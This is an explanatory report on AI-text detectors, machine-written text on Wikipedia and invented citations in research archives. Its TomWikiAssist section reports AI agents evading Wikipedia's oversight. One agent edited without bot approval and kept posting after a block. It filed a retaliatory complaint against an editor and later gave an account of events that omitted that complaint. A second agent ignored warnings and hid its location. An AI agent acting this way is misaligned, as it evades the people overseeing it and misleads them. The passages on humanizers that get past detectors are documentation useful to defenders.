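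Other detectors either wrongly flagged more human text or missed more machine-written text. Epoch AI found that Originality.ai wrongly flagged 4% of the human passages overall and 10% of the human-written fiction. Nakajima and Mizuno tried four freely available detectors, which missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model. Of 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had flagged, GPTZero classified 108 as human-written. Given Pangram's low false-positive rate, GPTZero probably misclassified most of those 108.

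### Why new models get through

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to control what each had learned. Detectors trained on one model's rewrites caught a median of 99.9% of that model's other rewrites. Those trained only on earlier models from the same company usually caught more than 85% of a newer model's rewrites. They failed badly on two models, catching only 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. These two models' vocabulary also differed most from that of their closest predecessors.

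Retraining a detector on the newest model isn't enough, because authors still use older ones. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2% of rewrites by GPT-4. Running all 23 detectors together caught almost all rewrites but flagged 12% of human abstracts, because each detector added its own false alarms. A single detector trained on all 23 models kept false alarms below 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

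In spring 2026, shortly after GPT-5.4 came out, version 3.2 of Pangram's detector classified two-thirds of the model's abstracts as human-written. When Pangram (2026) released version 3.3 in May, it acknowledged that the detector had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. The update considerably improved detection of GPT-5.4. A detector's published accuracy thus applies to the models its testers used, and it may be weeks or months after a new model's release before anyone knows how well the detector works on it.

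### Realistic Wikipedia edits

Many tests of detectors use whole articles that a model wrote about a topic. Wikipedia editors are more likely to want help with a particular task, such as summarising an existing article. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on three such tasks in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Four models wrote the opening paragraph of a new section, summarised an article for its introduction, or reworded a biased passage neutrally. Half of the texts in each comparison were human-written, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Classifiers trained on the task averaged 78% accuracy, and detectors without such training averaged 58%.

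TSM-Bench, which Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) published in May 2026 as *TSM-BENCH*, extends this to six models and 12 detectors, and adds the task of continuing a paragraph that a person began. Four ready-made detectors, including Binoculars, scored above 93% on articles that GPT-4o wrote in response to a generic one-line prompt. On the editing tasks they scored between 47% and 73%. These are the results for English across all six models:

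| Editing task | Binoculars | Classifiers trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Open a new section | 58% | 87% |
| Continue a human-written paragraph | 52% | 85% |
| Summarise an article | 60% | 91% |
| Neutralise a biased paragraph | 57% | 80% |
| Neutralise a biased sentence | 52% | 64% |

The trained classifiers' results in Portuguese and Vietnamese were within four points of their results in English. Binoculars did somewhat better in both languages than in English, but it never reached 70%.

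Realistic edits are harder to detect mainly because they resemble human text more closely. When a model writing a new section received questions about what the paragraph should cover and passages retrieved from the web, the overlap between its wording and the human original's was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.17 with a bare prompt. When a model continues a human's paragraph, the human sentences also weaken the statistical signal that Binoculars relies on. If the text is a single sentence, any detector has little to analyze.

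Training on generic articles also makes a classifier rely on the wrong features. Quaremba and colleagues found that one such classifier relied on section formatting, such as the symbols "==" and "#". It did well on other generic text but got no more than 73% of the English editing tasks right. A classifier trained on editing tasks averaged about 90% across editing tasks and generic texts, so better training data should help. That data has to cover several tasks, because a classifier trained on only one usually did poorly on the others.

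Even at 91% accuracy, only about 35% of flags would be right if a detector erred equally often on human and machine text and 5% of incoming text was machine-written. The low scores for neutralised sentences, however, partly reflect how the benchmark defines machine text. Human editors who neutralise an English sentence delete 14% of its words and add 7% on average, and the models made similarly light edits. The result is mostly the original author's sentence, so it is AI-assisted rather than machine-written, and labelling it human is not a serious error. The benchmark also includes neither Pangram nor GPTZero, and its models are from the generation of GPT-4o. It is strong evidence against relying on open detectors for short edits, but weaker evidence about commercial detectors and full articles.

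### Writers whose first language is not English

In 2023 Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. A likely cause is the predictability of the essays, since people with smaller vocabularies tend to choose more common words. With error rates this high, a flag on such an essay is not useful evidence that a machine wrote it.

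Later results on non-native writing are much better. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on essays by English learners and on grammar-corrected versions of the same essays, and it classified 99.67% of each set correctly. Pangram's makers say that version 3.3 flagged none of the 91 non-native essays in the 2023 test set. But zero out of 91 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. The essays have also been public for years, and Pangram's makers warn in the model card that developers can easily train on a public benchmark. They also list fewer false positives on non-native writing among the improvements over version 3.2, so the problem had not quite gone away by early 2026.

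The remaining bias may have a different cause. If non-native speakers use models more often to polish their writing, a detector that picks up polishing will flag their text more often, even if it makes no mistakes. Whether that is unfair depends on what the editor does with the flag.

### Disguised and mixed text

Writers can try to evade a detector by paraphrasing the text or running it through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites machine text to make it look human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that high Pangram scores on machine-written text largely disappeared after humanizing. Pangram's maker says that Pangram 4 catches 98.83% of text from 13 common humanizers, but it may miss text from a new humanizer, just as it may miss text from a new model.

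A prompt can be enough to get machine-written text past a detector. Epoch AI showed models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results overall, and about a quarter or more in scientific writing. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 33 scientific passages. Asking for a general change of voice is much less effective. When Hans and colleagues had a model write like a pirate, Binoculars' miss rate rose by only one percentage point.

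Mixed text poses a different problem because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't suit it. Pangram and GPTZero both have intermediate labels, but these are less reliable than the plain "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a test of both detectors on application essays written before ChatGPT. Both rarely marked an essay as AI, but Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" counted as a flag. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" and also accepted less confident verdicts. An editor who treats "mixed" as proof therefore loses the low false positive rate that is these programs' main strength.

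### The signs that Wikipedia's editors look for

Wikipedia editors also judge a text by reading it. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group, maintains Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, which lists patterns with examples from real articles and drafts. The guide attributes many of these patterns to a model's tendency to replace rare, specific facts with common, flattering generalities. For example, a model might turn the inventor of the first train-coupling device into "a revolutionary titan of industry".

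The signs of machine-written text have changed along with the models. Early on, users sometimes pasted in a chatbot's entire reply, including its remarks to the user or a disclaimer about when its training data ended. Stock phrases were another sign. An edit from June 2023 describes an Ethiopian town as "nestled" in a "breathtaking region" with "a rich cultural heritage". Newer models produce subtler praise, so editors now pay more attention to how a passage is built. Typical patterns are a sentence that ends in an "-ing" phrase about the subject's importance, a list of media outlets offered as proof of fame, and an opinion credited to a named source that never expressed it. An August 2025 edit claimed that news coverage of incidents near an Adelaide restaurant underlined its role as a well-known late-night venue, and cited a reference that did not exist. This kind of sign is more useful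 than a suspicious word because somebody can check the claim.

Editing behaviour can provide evidence that the prose doesn't. Asterisks around text meant to be bold suggest that it was pasted from a chatbot, because Wikipedia uses different markup. The guide mentions edit summaries that describe removing a promotional tone when the edit added one, and a help-desk post that cited "WP:BIOSIG", a Wikipedia shortcut that doesn't exist. If someone who has always written short, uneven sentences posts three long, polished articles within twenty minutes, other editors have reason to ask how they were written. A passage that was already in an article before November 2022 is very unlikely to have come from a chatbot.

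None of these signs is proof, because models learned their habits from human writing. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes the guide as saying that its list is "not a ban on certain words, phrases, or punctuation", including em dashes. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* reports that the guide advises editors to look for a combination of signs. The guide also asks editors not to just remove the signs, because that leaves any false claims in place and makes them harder to find.

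Readers vary greatly in skill. The guide cites one study in which people did no better than chance, and another in which they recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Heavy users of language models judge correctly about 90% of the time. The guide infers that an expert who tags ten pages as machine-written has probably tagged one wrongly, but this is true only if about half of the pages the expert reads are machine-written. If 5% are, and the expert is equally good at recognising both kinds, about two-thirds of the tags will be wrong.

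### What a flag justifies

A detector's flag is a good reason to check a text's sources. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes using Pangram this way on participants' edits. If Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the contributor to confirm every claim by quoting the passage that supports it. Staff accept text that passes this check, whether or not a machine wrote it. The organisation has found that flagged text is very likely to fail verification, so the check is usually worthwhile, and a wrongly flagged writer can clear the text by quoting its sources.

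For a full-length English text, a plain "AI" verdict from a detector with a false positive rate near 0.02% is strong evidence that a model produced much of the wording. The verdict doesn't establish who supplied the ideas. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) argues this while accepting that detectors can be highly accurate, and notes that the documentation for the detector Pangram treats AI translations as outside the tool's scope. A flagged article may therefore be a translation that a bilingual editor has checked, which English Wikipedia allows.

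A flag alone also doesn't justify a penalty. At a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, a preprint server that screened 40,000 human-written papers a month would wrongly flag about eight of them. Detectors make some of the same mistakes, so a second detector's agreement adds less evidence than independent confirmation would. If the false alarms of Nakajima and Mizuno's 23 detectors had been independent, the combined screen would have flagged 21% of human-written abstracts instead of 12%.

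The lack of a flag is only weak evidence that a person wrote a text. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submissions are machine-written, all by a model like Muse-Glimmer. At the rates Nakajima and Mizuno measured, Pangram would flag about ten of them and almost no human work. Nearly every flag would be correct, but Pangram would miss the other 40 machine-written submissions.

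## Machine-written text in Wikipedia

Published estimates of how much machine-written text Wikipedia receives range from about 1% to about 20%. They conflict less than this range suggests, because researchers counted different things at different times. None of them measures how much of the text is wrong. The best evidence on that comes from an organisation whose staff spent a month checking the cited sources.

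### Counts of new articles

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* was the first systematic count and is now a historical baseline. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English Wikipedia articles of at least 100 words that users created in August 2024. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of articles from before March 2022. GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles (5.36%), and subtracting the 1% gives the study's estimate of 4.36%. Binoculars flagged 96. The detectors flagged smaller shares of articles in German, French and Italian.

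Only 45 articles were on both lists, but this overlap is stronger evidence than either total. The detectors had flagged 39 and 31 of the older articles, with none in common. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of articles, independently of the other, about 0.3 articles out of the 2,909 new ones would be on both lists by chance, so nearly all of the 45 were probably machine-written. The articles that only one detector flagged are more doubtful, because each detector would have wrongly flagged about 29. That is about a quarter of the 111 articles that only GPTZero flagged and more than half of the 51 that only Binoculars flagged.

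In *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles...*, a review of the study for The Signpost, Bayer objected that the researchers had not counted how many of the flagged articles Wikipedia's editors had already caught. Most of the 45 carried some kind of warning, and moderators had deleted several. The study therefore measures how much AI-generated text arrives at Wikipedia, but not how much of it readers see. Bayer also doubted the baseline, because the older articles came from a dataset that the AI company Hugging Face had prepared with different software, and detectors can react to small differences in formatting. Such differences could have affected both detectors, so even the overlap between their results is uncertain.

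*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined how article content and page views had changed over time, and estimated the impact of language models at about 1% in certain categories. Most Wikipedia articles are older than ChatGPT, so a study that includes them should find a smaller impact than one limited to new articles.

Huang and colleagues also simulated what could happen if language models influenced more of Wikipedia's text. Some tests of translation software compare its output with reference translations taken from Wikipedia. If a language model has shaped those references, scores may rise and the ranking of the competing models may change, presumably because one model's phrasing resembles another's. The other simulation tested retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up passages and answers from them. This may work less well when models have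 contaminated the passages. They say that models have not yet fully changed Wikipedia's language or its structure of knowledge.

Wiki Education, a nonprofit that brings in about 19% of all new active editors on English Wikipedia, checked its own participants' work for AI-generated text. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Sage Ross ran all 3,078 new articles that participants had created since 2022 through the detector Pangram, which flagged 178 of them (5.8%). It flagged no articles from before ChatGPT, and a larger share every term afterwards. In the organisation's student programme, the flag rate peaked in spring 2025, then fell to just above 10% once staff began warning participants, Wiki Education reported in mid-2026.

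The highest figures come from WikiProject AI Cleanup, the volunteer group that maintains Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder, worked with Pangram, whose detector flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% to 16% in early 2026. Lebleu gave these figures in an interview with Eliza Strickland that IEEE Spectrum published on 21 October 2026. They appear in Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia...* (2026), a French summary of the interview. AI agents wrote the summary and, according to the site, no person read it before publication, so the figures call for a little more caution than a direct quotation would.

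| Count | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff | 2,909 new English articles, August 2024 | 4.36%, after subtracting false alarms |
| Huang and colleagues | Articles in certain categories | About 1% |
| Wiki Education | 3,078 new articles by its participants, 2022 to mid-2025 | 5.8% flagged |
| WikiProject AI Cleanup and Pangram | New articles and drafts, late 2025 | About 20% flagged |
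| WikiProject AI Cleanup and Pangram | New articles and drafts, early 2026 | 15% to 16% flagged |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the gap between 4% and 20% is probably real growth, since more than a year passed between the two counts and Wiki Education's figures rose steeply over part of that time. But the later count also includes drafts awaiting approval, many of which reviewers reject. Drafts seem likely to contain more machine-written text than published articles do, in which case the share among newly published articles is below 20%.

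The detectors also differ in how much they miss. If π is the true share of machine-written articles, s the share of those that a detector catches and f its false positive rate, then the share it flags is πs + (1 − π)f, and so

π = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

GPTZero flagged 5.36% of the August 2024 articles, and its false positive rate, f, was about 1%. If it caught every machine-written article, the true share, π, is 4.4%, but if it caught only half, π is 8.9%. Brooks and colleagues didn't try to measure s, the fraction it caught, so they present their estimate as a lower bound.

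Lebleu likewise regards the Pangram figures as a cautious minimum, because the detector flagged nothing written before ChatGPT. With f close to zero, the flagged share is πs, so the decline in early 2026 could reflect a fall in either π or s. For example, if 22% of new articles and drafts were machine-written in both periods, but Pangram caught 90% of them in late 2025 and only 70% a few months later because people had moved to newer models, the flagged share would fall from about 20% to about 15%. Lebleu does not know whether the decline came from weaker detection or from Wikipedia's new rules.

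*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that uncorrected detector flags put the share of machine-written web pages before ChatGPT substantially higher than its corrected estimate did. After correction, it estimated that about one in four web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. Machine-written text may not be much rarer in Wikipedia's new material than on the rest of the web, though the Wikipedia count is a few months older and covers only new pages.

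According to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*, the former Spanish Wikimedia member Miguel García said in 2024 that the number of AI-generated articles had peaked when ChatGPT came out and had since stabilised. The numbers above fit badly with this earlier claim, but he may have been describing the crude early pages that anyone could recognise.

### Unsupported citations

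After Pangram flagged the 178 articles, about half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking them against their sources. They expected to find citations to works that did not exist, but only 7% of the articles, about a dozen, had any.

More than two-thirds of the articles failed verification. In a typical failure, a plausible sentence cited a real and apparently relevant source that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

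A citation to a real work that doesn't support the claim is harder to deal with than an invented reference. A search for the title won't expose the problem, so the checker has to obtain the work and read enough of it to be sure the claim is absent. Even then, the checker doesn't know whether the claim is true. Another book may support it, but finding that book means doing the research that the contributor skipped.

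Citations that do not support their claims are partly a side effect of web search, which gives chatbots real documents to cite. A model draws on both the documents it retrieves and its training data, so it may cite a source that the claim did not come from. It may also have retrieved only a summary or a few paragraphs of the source. Lebleu told IEEE Spectrum that wholly invented references have become rarer, but citations that do not support their claims are extremely common.

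WikiProject AI Cleanup uses the article on *Estola albosignata*, a species of beetle, as one of its examples. According to *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the volunteers' work, the article contained AI-written passages that cited one German and one French source. Both sources existed, so searching for their titles would not have revealed the problem. But both were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

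To discover this, a volunteer had to open two specialist texts and read enough German and French to see what they were about. Most readers of an English article about an obscure beetle would do neither, and might find the foreign references reassuring. A glance at the right page was enough here because the subject was wrong. If the French text had been about *Estola albosignata* but lacked the cited fact, the volunteer would have had to read all of it.

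Oliver Wunsch, the art historian, told Wiki Education's September panel that chatbots favour freely available web pages over authoritative books and scholarship behind paywalls. That makes their citations easier to check, but a fully verifiable article may still rest on weaker sources than a specialist would have chosen.

The audit is seriously limited because staff reviewed only the flagged articles. Without a comparison group of unflagged articles by similar newcomers, nobody can say how much worse the machine-written ones were. People also misread and misquote sources. Bayer mentions a system built on a language model that wrote articles about genes with fewer "hallucinated" references than Wikipedia's human editors had produced. A system designed for one type of article, with its sources supplied, can evidently do much better than a student with a chatbot. Still, a human newcomer who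 reads the sources is very unlikely to get nearly every cited sentence wrong, so the audit is good evidence that pasting in chatbot text was a bad way to write an article in the years it covers. It is weaker evidence about models released since then. The panel in September 2026 described the same weakness, but nobody has repeated the audit on the same scale.

More than 30,000 references and footnotes in Wikipedia lead to 2,187 French-language news sites that the French outlet Next has identified as largely AI-generated, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). Next's full list has about 20,000 such sites, so Wikipedia cites roughly one in nine of them. An editor who checks one of these references may find that it matches the article's claim, but this establishes only that the two texts agree. The cited claims are not necessarily false, and some of the references may date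 from before a site began publishing AI text. Truong (2026), in *IA et faux médias*, announced that Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France, was working with Next on a moderation tool aimed at such sites.

### Who adds machine-written text

Lebleu gives three main motives for adding machine-written text: self-promotion, planting a hoax, and the mistaken belief that the text is accurate and helpful. Brooks and colleagues found examples of most of these when they read the edit histories of the 45 articles that both detectors flagged.

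Eight of the 45 promoted small businesses, restaurants, websites or similar ventures. They were often their creator's first page and typically cited only the thing they advertised. One cited a personal YouTube video about a winery, and the video had fewer than 100 views. Another described an estate in the United Kingdom and its supposedly notable former residents. The moderator who deleted it found that every link was dead except one to the town council, whose page did not mention the estate. One reference was labelled "fictional", and the house was for sale. It is unclear whether that page was an advertisement or a hoax. Ross told the September panel that AI lets promoters work at a much larger scale, and that even obscure articles have become targets because chatbots pick up new edits quickly.

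Eight more articles promoted a political view. One user wrote five articles about contentious episodes in Albanian history. On one day in August 2024, this user changed the result of one conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", deleted text that supported the old wording, and within an hour created an article about a related uprising, with "Albanian victory" as the result. Moderators deleted the pages and banned the user for operating several accounts. People fought over such articles long before language models, but now one person can write three in a day, each in the tone of an encyclopedia.

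Students are a different case, because most of them mean well. When Wiki Education questioned students' work, many swore that they had written it themselves, and many said that they had only used Grammarly, a writing assistant, to tidy their text. In the organisation's experience, Grammarly's small corrections never set off the detector, but its features for composing text do. A student could easily move from one to the other without noticing. In seven classes, students filled in an anonymous survey whenever they used an AI tool. They called the tool helpful in 87% of the 102 responses, mostly for finding gaps in articles and sources to fill them. None reported using it to draft text, though they had an obvious reason not to. The survey still suggests that students can get help from a chatbot and do the reading and writing themselves.

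Some flagged text was already in Wikipedia. Participants copied a section of an existing article into a practice page to work on it, and Pangram flagged the copy because someone outside the programme had earlier pasted chatbot text into the article.

Translators account for a further share. In three of the 45 cases, the user had labelled the work as a translation, for instance of pages on Portuguese history. In the Italian edition, one contributor had translated 57 articles from French. Binoculars flagged all 57 and GPTZero none, which is why Binoculars gave the higher rate for Italian. Mistranslations are especially hard to spot because the citations are copied from the original article, where they supported the original sentence, but they don't support a translation that has changed its meaning. Translation can also carry a machine-written article into another language edition, where editors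 have no record of how it was first written.

Other pages seemed to be written by enthusiasts who knew a narrow subject, such as snakes, fungi, Indian cooking or American football players, and used a model as a writing tool. Brooks and colleagues say these pages often had a good structure and high-quality citations. They do not report opening the cited sources, though, and Wiki Education's staff found that most of the edits they later reverted had seemed acceptable at first.

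### TomWikiAssist

In March 2026, Wikipedia volunteers dealt with an account run by TomWikiAssist, an AI agent (a language model running in software that lets it act without step-by-step instructions). It used Anthropic's Claude and a program called OpenClaw. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), the agent's operator was the chief technology officer of a company called Covexent. ForkLog reported that the agent wrote articles on AI safety and forecasting, including ones on Constitutional AI, Scalable Oversight and Long Bets. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the affair, describes the Long Bets page as competent enough to pass a casual review.

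Volunteers who review new articles recognised the style and flagged it on 6 March. When they asked, the agent said it was an AI, and it added a notice to its user page accepting responsibility for the accuracy of its edits. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in systems built on Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Lebleu then blocked the account because, Gizmodo reported, it had run bot scripts without the approval Wikipedia requires.

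The agent could still post after the block, because blocked accounts can usually edit their own discussion page. Several days later Lebleu asked there what the agent had been for, and it answered at length and gave the name of its supposed operator. An editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. The public record of the code's revisions suggests that the operator had changed it in the meantime. The agent then posted a complaint accusing an editor of incivility and harassment, and asked any uninvolved editor to file it formally. Administrators responded by stopping the account from editing its discussion page. In posts on an outside blog, the agent called the block fair but the questioning hostile, and did not mention the complaint.

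The damage to the encyclopedia was slight, and editors spent far more time on the conversation than on the articles. The case mainly exposed gaps in Wikipedia's safeguards. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real name, but it is unclear whom to hold responsible when a program does so, or how to tell whether the name is right. The promise on the user page also gave little assurance, because a program faces no consequences for breaking it.

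Editors had been debating agents since mid-February, in a thread that grew to more than 140 comments. Some thought the existing rule against bot-like editing already covered agents. Others answered that the rule targets speed and volume, and an agent can edit as slowly as a person. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had edited across many subjects, ignored warnings, and hidden its location by connecting through household internet addresses. It stopped when administrators blocked it. Neither account was hard to catch, so the number of better-disguised agents can't be estimated from these two cases.

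### Finding and repairing the text

WikiProject AI Cleanup began in December 2023, when several editors chatting on Discord noticed strange new articles that used the same stock phrases. Some ended with a section on why the subject was important. Lebleu told 404 Media (*The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*) that the group had reproduced the style with ChatGPT, and that knowing its catchphrases helped them find the worst pages quickly. As those phrases became less common in model output, the group shifted towards checking sources and contributors' behaviour.

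In the group's guide, as 林 summarises it, a volunteer starts with a suspicious sentence and checks whether the citation supports it. The volunteer then reads the first version of the article and other recent additions by the user who added the sentence, to learn how far the problem extends. A tool called WikiBlame finds the edit that introduced a given phrase. Next the volunteer talks to the user, who may not know there is a rule, and uses a noticeboard to report any problem too large for one person to handle.

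One member of the group built a program that compares each source cited on a page with the claim attached to it. The program relies on a language model and makes mistakes, but it can find citations whose sources clearly don't support the claim across many pages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, built Paste Check, which has been on by default in English Wikipedia since 24 September 2026. When a user pastes a long enough passage, Paste Check looks for hidden information that text copied from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek can carry. If it finds any, it prompts the user to choose whether to remove the passage, and requests a reason if the user keeps it. It detects only text that still carries this information, and cannot determine whether the citations are reliable.

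After confirming a problem, volunteers have to decide what can be saved. Wiki Education's staff moved recent work back to the contributors' practice pages. If a subject deserved an article but most of the text had failed verification, they cut the article down to a short stub. They proposed deleting articles they thought were beyond repair, including some whose content was entirely invented, but other editors cancelled several of these proposals. Wikipedia's ordinary deletion process lets any editor object, which protects good articles from hasty removal but can also delay the removal of well-written fabrications.

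Checking machine-written text takes much longer than adding it. Wiki Education estimates that its staff spent far more time on the 178 articles than the contributors had, and that verifying a machine-written article takes longer than researching and writing one from scratch. AI Cleanup's volunteers become suspicious when, for example, a user posts five articles of several thousand words within five minutes. If each article had 40 citations, and a volunteer needed five minutes to open each source and look for the claim, checking all five articles would take nearly 17 hours. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, cites Zhou and colleagues, who call this a "paradox of participation": models make it easier to contribute, but leave editors to evaluate, verify and adapt the generated text.

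### Language editions with few editors

English Wikipedia can absorb some of this work because it has thousands of regular editors. Smaller editions often have only a handful, and many already contained large amounts of automatic text before chatbots existed. Reeves and Simperl report that software generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and that a single user generated over a million articles of disputed quality in Egyptian Arabic. These articles, like Lsjbot's in Cebuano, show how easily one person with a program can outproduce everyone else in a small edition. They came from older methods, so they are not evidence of how much text language models have added.

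Bayer summarises a study of Wikipedia's decision to add Google Translate to its translation tool in 2019. The number of translated articles then rose by 149% across more than a hundred languages. Much of that was surely useful, since it gave readers articles that their language had lacked. But the gain depends on somebody correcting the output, and translation software tends to be worst in languages with little written text to train on, which often have the fewest editors.

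The other defences are weaker there too. English-language lists of telltale phrases do not work in other languages, and in one test even Pangram 4 missed 29% of non-English machine-written texts. Organised cleanup has also spread slowly. Even in a language as large as Chinese, Wikipedia's AI cleanup project was a placeholder page less than a month old when 林 looked in October 2026.

The Greenlandic Wikipedia is an extreme case. Fewer than 60,000 people speak the language, and almost none of them edited the site. Outsiders who did not know Greenlandic filled much of it with machine translations they could not check. Kenneth Wehr, who was running the edition nearly alone, deleted large parts of it. In 2025 he asked for it to be closed, and Wikimedia's language committee agreed.

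## References to works that do not exist

Papers that appeared in four large archives in 2025 contained an estimated 147,000 references to works that do not exist. Invented references are the clearest measure of contamination by error, because whether a cited work exists is a yes-or-no question that a program can check by searching a catalogue. Citations of real works that don't support the claim are probably more common, as they were in the Wikipedia articles that Wiki Education's staff checked, but nobody has a reliable way to count them across millions of papers.

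### How a model makes up a reference

A model that answers from memory assembles a reference from likely parts. For a paper on machine learning, *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the surname "Vaswani" and the conference NeurIPS. The study asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and the models invented between 14% and 95% of the references they gave.

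Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, ran a similar test in medicine. They removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the model named a work that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the list of authors was right only about half the time. In the incorrect lists, the model typically gave the correct first author and made up the rest.

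Some models decline to answer when they lack the information. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and invented a reference in 10.2% of its responses, the lowest rate in the test. When it did answer, it invented a reference 21.3% of the time. At the other extreme, the small model Ministral 3B invented references 98.4% of the time.

Fifty of the 69 passages contained an invented reference when they were published. The models rarely reproduced those references and usually made up new ones, so a blacklist of known fake references would catch few future ones.

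These rates are higher than authors would get from tools that look papers up. Research search tools such as Consensus and Undermind retrieve real records, then have a model write an answer that cites them by number. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, explains that ordinary code can then check each number against the retrieved records and fill in the bibliographic details. Tay ran 100 references from these two tools through a checker. It flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty details. The test was small, but the tools' design gives good reason to expect the same result in a larger one.

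### Estimating the total

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest count so far, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 onwards. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv, the social science archive SSRN, and a random 10% sample of journal articles in PubMed Central.

*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes how the team matched references to known works. They set aside the 18.2% of references that give no title. For the rest, they searched the combined records of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large open catalogues of research, and compared each cited title with the 20 most similar ones. They accepted a match if the titles differed by at most three characters, if the longer title began or ended with the shorter one, or if the differences made up at most a tenth of the titles' combined length. This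 step matched 95.1% of references.

Many of the remaining references were to news articles or policy reports, or had titles that the software had extracted wrongly. The team used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove the non-academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again cut it to 1.54%. Finally, the team searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found the work itself or at least three records that cited it. One record would not have been enough, because Google Scholar may have picked up an invented work from the paper in which it first appeared.

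Some real references fail all these steps. The share that failed was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, so Zhao and colleagues treat the level in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, as the method's own error rate. They count only the excess over that baseline as invented references:

U_ijt = α + ε_t + γ_j + η_ijt

Here U is 1 if reference i, which cites a work in venue j, is unmatched in month t, and 0 if it is matched. α is a constant, γ_j allows for works from some journals and conferences being harder to match than others, and η is random error. The quantity of interest is ε_t, the rise in the unmatched rate since November 2022. Multiplying it by R_t, the number of references that month, gives the number of invented ones:

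N_t = R_t × ε_t

Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 references were unmatched in November 2022 and 90 are unmatched now. The method estimates that 40 in 10,000 are invented, but it cannot identify which ones. An unmatched reference picked at random would have only a 44% chance of being invented.

Subtracting the baseline removes errors that were as common in 2022 as they are today, but not errors that have become more common since. For instance, catalogues take time to add new works, so recent papers may cite more works that are real but not yet listed. The Google Scholar search should find most of these. The method compares only titles, so it accepts references that attach a real title to invented authors, which makes the estimate too low.

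| Archive | Share of references invented, August 2025 | Number that month | Rise in papers with up to 10% of references unmatched | Rise in papers with half or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 points | 0.10 points |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 points | 0.17 points |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 points | 2.0 points |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

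The data end in August 2025, so Zhao and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts and extended it to December, which gave 146,932 invented references for the whole year. PubMed Central's count, evidently scaled up from the 10% sample, makes up nearly two-thirds of the August total. SSRN's rate is by far the highest but is based on the least data, since its monthly count implies only about 40,000 usable references, compared with about 860,000 for arXiv.

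### Who cites invented works

Most of the growth was in papers where up to a tenth of the references were unmatched. This suggests that the increase didn't come mainly from a few careless people writing papers full of invented references, since the last column of the table would then have grown fastest. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors ask a model for references, get a mixture of real and invented ones, and use some without looking them up. In line with this, arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), as did individual papers with more of these signs.

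Authors who cite invented works tend to be less experienced. On arXiv, last authors on papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. The gap was 63% on bioRxiv, 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of invented references. People new to a field are less likely to notice that a reference looks wrong, and a small team has fewer people who might notice.

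By 2025 these authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues conclude that language models may be helping inexperienced or careless researchers to publish more. Some of this catching up would have happened anyway, because early-career researchers usually publish more over time. The main comparison did not account for this, since it matched papers by date and field but not by career stage.

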